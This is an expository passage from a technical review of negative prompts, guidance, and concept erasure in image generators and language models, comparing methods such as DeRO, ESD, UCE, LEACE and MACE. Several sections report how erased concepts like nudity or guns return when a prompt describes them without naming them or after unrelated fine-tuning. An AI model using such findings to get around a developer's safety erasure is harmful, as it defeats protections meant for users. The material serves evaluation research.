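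The exact rates are uncertain. A second judge, which Guo and Du trained on pictures they had labeled themselves, scored the two versions of value sign flip at 33.0% and 41.5%, still above NASA (22.4%) and NAG (at most 16.8%). The comparison may also favor their method, because they wrote their own version of NASA and adjusted NAG's settings by hand, and developers rarely tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own. A wider search partly answers this concern. They tried 287 combinations of settings for NAG and 66 for their own method, and NAG's image quality still collapsed before it removed half of the targets.

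Two closed generators received the same requests, with "but with no" and the unwanted part added to the main prompt. GPT-4o left the part out 70.5% of the time and Nano Banana 49.8%. The best result therefore came from a plain negative instruction to a generator built on a language model. A third approach, generating a picture normally and then telling an editing model to remove the part, succeeded 48.8% of the time but took 55 seconds per picture, compared with 3 seconds for value sign flip.

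### Editing the text embedding

A program can also alter the prompt's embedding, the numbers that the text encoder produces, before sampling begins. Park, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Negation without Confusion*, propose a method of this kind called DeRO. For the prompt "a bakery with no bread", it works as follows:

1. A language model writes prompts full of bread, such as one about loaves on display shelves, and prompts that describe a bakery with clean or empty shelves and never mention bread.
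2. The text encoder converts both sets into embeddings. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then finds the main direction in each set. Call them the bread direction and the scene direction.
3. The program projects the original embedding onto the scene direction and removes whatever lies along the bread direction. It then repeats this with the two operations in the opposite order.
4. The sum of the two results replaces the original embedding.

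Removing the bread direction alone tends to take some of the bakery's appearance with it, and the second calculation is there to restore it.

The researchers tested DeRO on 480 prompts. A model answered questions about each picture, and the score is the share of its answers that agreed with the prompt. The table gives the scores for the generator FLUX.1.

| Word in the prompt | Unmodified | With NAG | With DeRO |
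|---|---|---|---|
| missing | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.765 |
| empty | 0.450 | 0.820 | 0.951 |
| nothing | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.868 |
| nobody | 0.805 | 0.820 | 1.000 |
| without | 0.250 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| no | 0.762 | 0.942 | 0.802 |
| Average | 0.661 | 0.826 | 0.842 |

DeRO has the best average by only 0.016, mainly because of its scores on "empty" and "nobody". NAG did much better on "no", which is closer to an ordinary negative instruction. DeRO also raised the average on three Stable Diffusion models, by 0.04 to 0.14. In a user study, 32 people chose DeRO for matching the prompt 54% of the time and NAG 35% of the time.

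These scores seem to depend a lot on the test. In another comparison in the same paper, DeRO scores only 0.556 on FLUX.1, presumably with different prompts or settings.

Some of the benefit may also come from the language model rather than the arithmetic. To find the scene direction, the model has to describe a bakery without bread in positive terms, which is what a prompt rewriter does. When Huang and colleagues gave open generators prompts rewritten this way, the unwanted objects almost disappeared. The main comparisons for DeRO don't include giving FLUX.1 only a bread-free description, so they can't show whether editing the embedding improves on rewriting the prompt.

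Park, Singh and colleagues attribute the failures to strong associations, such as the one between bakeries and bread. They write that generators reliably leave out weakly associated objects, such as bread in an ordinary room. But in Huang and colleagues' pictures of bathrooms, open generators often drew a horse that the prompt had excluded, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Association probably makes removal harder, but naming an unrelated object can be enough to make it appear.

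### Guidance in language models

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applied the same formula to language models. As *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) explains, the program computes the probability of each possible next token with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference between the logarithms:

new score = log p(without prompt) + γ × (log p(with prompt) − log p(without prompt))

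Softmax turns the new scores back into probabilities. As in image generators, a negative prompt can supply the reference.

One way to strengthen a ban is to use the same question without the ban as the reference. The table shows invented probabilities for the question about France, with γ = 2, so each token's new probability is proportional to the square of its probability with the ban, divided by its probability without it.

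| First token | Without the ban | With the ban | After guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 90% | 40% | 5% |
| "The" | 6% | 40% | 69% |
| "Lyon" | 4% | 20% | 26% |

The instruction alone leaves "Paris" at a 40% probability, and guidance reduces it to 5%. Unlike a token ban, guidance favors the tokens that the instruction made more likely, such as "The". But it also makes the wrong answer, "Lyon", more likely.

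Guidance should therefore help when an instruction has too little effect, which was the usual problem in Rana's experiment, but do harm when an instruction backfires. If a ban raised a word's probability, guidance would raise it further, just as it amplifies the effect of "lamp" in "a desk without a lamp". So guidance could make many prohibitions work in language models but worsen many in image generators.

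Guidance can also boost very unlikely tokens. Suppose a nonsensical token has a probability of 0.1% with the ban and 0.0001% without it. Guidance would make it as likely as "Lyon", because the ban raises its probability a thousandfold. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* addresses this by excluding any token whose probability under the normal prompt is below a threshold.

The method also requires a second run of the model for every token and access to the full set of probabilities, so someone using a chatbot through a company's website can't apply it. A developer with an open model could use Rana's 2,500 prompts to test whether guidance reduces the 44% failure rate for nearly certain words and whether the replacement answers are any good.

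## Removing a concept from a model

A negative prompt affects only the outputs generated with it. Concept erasure changes the model itself, so that it no longer produces or represents a concept. The developer names the concept once, when making the edit. The change then applies to every user and every prompt, including prompts that never mention the concept, and developers intend it to be permanent.

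Interest in erasure grew because other ways of restricting openly released image generators worked poorly. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit pictures, which anyone with the code could switch off. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit pictures from the training data and trained a new model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. On the same 4,703 test prompts, version 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts and version 2.0 produced 417.

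### Erased Stable Diffusion

The method that Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues proposed, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the concept's name. It trains a copy of the generator towards this target:

ε_θ(x_t, c, t) ← ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η · [ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t)]

- x_t is the half-formed picture at step t.
- c is the text that names the concept, such as "lamp".
- θ* stands for the original model's weights, which stay fixed, and θ for the copy's weights, which change.
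- ε is a model's noise prediction. Where c is missing from the brackets, the prompt is empty.
- η is the strength of the erasure.

The part in square brackets is the change that the word "lamp" makes to the original model's prediction. Classifier-free guidance adds a multiple of this change, whereas ESD subtracts a multiple of it. In the desk example, the lamp figure was 1.0 for the prompt "lamp" and 0 for the empty prompt. With η = 1, the target is −1.0, so the copy learns to respond to "lamp" by moving the picture away from lamps.

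Training repeats these steps 1,000 times:

1. The copy starts to generate a picture from the prompt "lamp" and stops partway, which gives x_t. The developer therefore needs no pictures of lamps.
2. The original model predicts the noise in x_t twice, once with the prompt "lamp" and once with an empty prompt.
3. The program combines the two predictions into the target.
4. It adjusts the copy's weights so that the copy's own prediction for "lamp" moves closer to the target.

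ESD computes its target by dividing each picture's probability by the probability that the picture shows the concept, with the latter raised to the power η. It has side effects similar to those of ordinary negative prompts, which Chang and colleagues attributed to the same kind of division. When the concept was nudity, η = 1 removed 83% of cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. Raising η to 10 removed 92% of cases but lowered accuracy by 34%.

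The result also depends on which weights the developer trains. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, where the text influences the picture. It mainly affects prompts that name the concept and leaves similar styles mostly intact, so it suits removing an artist's style. Another version, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers, which help to draw a thing whether or not the prompt names it. It suits removing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. On the 4,703 prompts, ESD-u reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134.

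In a small study, 13 people rated how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five real works, on a scale from 1 to 5. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21. Using the artist's name as a negative prompt lowered this to 2.22, and ESD-x lowered it to 1.12. Erasing whole objects was harder. After ESD-u erased churches, a classifier still recognized a church in 54% of pictures, because the training had removed details such as crosses but not the building itself.

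### Calculating new attention weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced this training with a calculation that takes less than a minute. Their method, UCE, edits the matrices that turn each text vector into a key and a value for cross-attention. Let W_old be one of these matrices and W its replacement. The method looks for the W that minimizes

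Σ_E ‖W c_i − W_old c*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

The first sum covers the set E of concepts to erase. It makes the new output for a concept c_i, such as an artist's name, match the old output for a replacement c*, such as "art". The second sum covers the set P of concepts to preserve, whose outputs should stay the same. Because every term is a squared distance, the best W has an exact formula:

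W = (Σ_E W_old c* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) · (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse at the end does not always exist. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a version of the loss with a third term that guarantees the inverse exists and helps to preserve other concepts.

Erasing one concept can also change the output for similar concepts. Suppose the vector for "lamp" is (1, 0) and the vector for "lantern" is (0.8, 0.6). If the edit changes the output for "lamp" and preserves the output for (0, 1), the output for "lantern" shifts by 80% as much as the output for "lamp". Preserving the output for "lantern" instead of (0, 1) prevents this shift, but in two dimensions, preserving both would conflict with erasing "lamp".

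Real text vectors have many more dimensions, but erasing too many concepts still damages the others. Out of 1,000 artists, UCE could erase 100 and preserve the other 900 with little harm to pictures of other things. When it erased 500, the score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 31.3 in the original model to 21.1, and image quality collapsed.

In tests on ten kinds of object, a classifier recognized the erased object in 2.6% of pictures made with UCE and 12.6% of those made with ESD-u, down from 78.2% with the original model. Accuracy on the other nine objects was 79.8% with UCE and 63.2% with ESD-u. However, these prompts all named the object, and UCE changes only what a word contributes to the picture, leaving the layers that draw the object unchanged.

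### Linear erasure in language models

*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method that removes information from a language model's internal vectors instead of changing its weights. For example, a vector that represents a short biography may reveal the person's gender, which a program that predicts professions should not use. *LEACE* replaces each vector x with

r(x) = x − S⁺ P S (x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector. The matrix S rescales the differences from the average so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the directions that correlate with the concept, and S⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original vector. Among edits of this general form, it changes the vectors as little as possible on average.

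The method comes with a proof that, after the edit, no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower expected loss than one that ignores the vector. This holds for any convex loss, which includes the losses developers normally use for training. The proof shows that this is true exactly when every group has the same average vector, for example when the average for biographies of men equals the average for biographies of women.

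Groups with the same average can still differ. Suppose one number in the vector is always 0 for men, but is −1 for half of the women and +1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so the guarantee holds, but a classifier that checks whether the number is 0 would always be right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can also still help rank pairs of cases, so the guarantee doesn't cover every use of such a score. After this kind of edit, the linear probes that Ramnauth and Scassellati used to look for forbidden concepts should fail, but this would not prove that the model had lost the concept.

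In a test on BERT reported in *LEACE*, removing gender lowered accuracy at predicting professions only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The researchers also removed information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun, from every layer of larger language models. This raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions made no difference, so the model relies heavily on this information. Neither experiment tested whether erasure stops a model from saying a particular word, and *LEACE* leaves narrower concepts and tests of behavior to future work.

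### How well erasure works now

After erasing a concept from an image generator, researchers check whether the concept is gone, whether other concepts remain, whether the pictures are still good, and whether the erasure withstands unusual prompts and later changes to the model. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five methods on 206 concepts, including objects, celebrities, art styles and logos. The table shows the results for 79 everyday objects. All the models are based on Stable Diffusion 1.4. MACE combines edits to the attention layers with a little fine-tuning.

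| Model | Erased object appears when named | Erased object appears when described | Unrelated objects appear on request | Similar objects appear on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 76.8% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% | 87.8% | 74.6% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% | 91.6% | 79.4% |

The "described" column uses long descriptions that avoid the object's name, such as a loyal companion with a wagging tail for "dog". MACE almost always removed an object when the prompt named it, but the object still appeared in 29.5% of pictures when the prompt described it. Erasing an object also affected similar objects more than unrelated ones, as in the lantern example. After bicycles were erased, for instance, the models had trouble drawing motorbikes. Two other methods, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not, hardly removed objects at all.

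UCE's 17.4% is much worse than the 2.6% from 2023. The two tests used different objects and classifiers, but the 2023 figure probably overstates how well UCE works on everyday objects.

FID, the usual measure of image quality, can miss this kind of damage. It compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real photographs, and lower scores are better. ESD scored 34.8 on the object prompts, better than the original model's 42.9, although it had lost a fifth of its ability to draw similar objects. Erasure can also have side effects that these measures don't cover. Wei and colleagues report that ESD increased the generator's bias towards men and towards white people. In their main table, the bias towards men rose in all five domains, but the scores for ethnicity stayed the same or fell.

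No method is best at everything. In a comparison of methods for erasing art styles, *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) found that ESD erased styles fairly strongly but considerably reduced image quality. RECE and SPEED, two methods that calculate the new weights directly, preserved quality but sometimes failed to erase the style.

Most of this evidence comes from old generators. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) tests its method on 100 erased and 100 retained concepts at a time, but its main experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) worked with newer generators, including FLUX.1-dev. They replaced the layer that passes the text encoder's output to the generator with one that has separate features for different concepts,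 then disabled the target's features. On FLUX, this removed art styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than earlier methods. But the method leaves the rest of the generator unchanged, so the generator may still be able to draw the target concept.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

The main dispute is whether these methods destroy a model's knowledge of a concept or only steer the model away from it. The 2023 paper on ESD said that erasure was permanent and that users could not get around it even with access to the weights. But later research has found that people can often recover erased concepts.

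Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish destruction, where the model can no longer draw the concept, from avoidance, where the prompt no longer leads to it. An ordinary test doesn't show which has happened. If the prompt is "dog" and the picture shows a beach, the model may still be able to draw dogs, since a generator also produces a normal picture when the prompt is a random string of letters.

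They tested seven methods on ten objects and three art styles. UCE and both versions of ESD behaved like avoidance, leaving clear traces of the concept in several kinds of test. Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make pictures of the target less likely, behaved more like destruction. Models trained with it also tended to draw the same nearby concept in place of the target, while ESD's substitutes varied more.

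More thorough removal also made models worse at drawing unrelated concepts. A classifier recognized those concepts in 75.0% of the pictures from UCE, but in only 52.2% of those from gradient ascent and 52.8% of those from STEREO. Like gradient ascent, STEREO resisted recovery well in some tests, but it left traces of the removed concept in others. A method that passes one test may therefore still not have destroyed the concept.

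Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, audited six methods and found that whether an erased concept returns also depends on the concept. Objects and nudity often returned, while most art styles and copyrighted characters returned little. The audit uses information from the original model, so some of what returned may have come from the audit instead of the edited model. Failing to recover a style doesn't prove it was removed either, because another test might recover it.

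The disagreement is partly about what it would mean to destroy a concept. A model that can draw shades, stems and light bulbs may assemble a lamp from a description, even if it has kept nothing specific to lamps. The results for described objects are therefore weaker evidence of avoidance than they first appear. Removing the model's ability to draw those parts as well would damage its pictures of many other things. Lu and colleagues raise a similar problem with art, asking whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also affect Edvard Munch's.

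Psychologists face a related question about whether suppression-induced forgetting weakens a memory or only its link to a cue.

### Concepts that return after ordinary fine-tuning

Better evidence for avoidance comes from fine-tuning an erased model for an unrelated purpose. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from Stable Diffusion, then taught the model to draw a particular dog from four pictures, using three common customization methods (DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion). The table shows how often the models produced a gun in one of the tests. Co-Erasing uses pictures as well as text, and SHACE is the researchers' own method.

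| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 14% | 10% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

Pictures of a dog can't teach a model what a gun looks like, so the increase for ESD after DreamBooth strongly suggests that the model had kept most of what it needed to draw one. Smaller changes are weaker evidence. UCE's rise from 8% to 10%, for example, could be a single picture, since all the rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 test cases.

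SHACE identifies 30 attention heads that change little during ordinary fine-tuning and leaves them unchanged during erasure. The idea is that later training tends to restore these heads' original behavior, so an erasure that depends on changing them won't last. Without any protected heads, guns returned in 34% of cases after DreamBooth. Protecting the chosen heads reduced this to 6%, but protecting 30 random heads reduced it to 4%. On a harder test, the chosen heads did better than the random ones both before and after fine-tuning, although fine-tuning raised the rate by about the same amount for both. An erasure's persistence may therefore depend more on limiting how much of the model it changes than on protecting these particular heads.

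*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports that after MACE erased cars from a model and the model was fine-tuned further, the prompt "A photo of an airplane" produced a car. Someone who customizes such a model could therefore get the unwanted content without asking for it or knowing that it was ever a problem.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that no current method of this kind, including theirs, can guarantee that a model won't relearn a concept from examples of it. Developers who release a model's weights can't control what others train it on, whereas a company that keeps its model private can control its training and repeat its tests after each update.

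### One desk without one lamp

Someone who wants a single picture of a desk without a lamp would gain very little from erasure. Their next picture might need a bedside lamp, and other users of the same model would also lose the ability to generate lamps. The model might also get worse at generating lanterns and candles. The edit requires access to the weights. In tests by Wei and colleagues, it took about 47 seconds per object with UCE and 14 minutes with ESD.

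If the prompt is just "a desk", UCE and ESD-x could easily leave a lamp in the image, because they mainly change the effect of the word "lamp". ESD-u would be more likely to remove the lamp, but it did more harm to other objects in the 2023 tests.

If the prompt is "a desk without a lamp", UCE could help by making "lamp" act like a harmless word. But the user can get a similar effect by deleting "without a lamp" from the prompt.

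Erasing a concept makes more sense when no user should be able to generate it, as with a generator that must never draw weapons. The developer would still need to check the output, because a prompt that describes a weapon without naming it may produce one.
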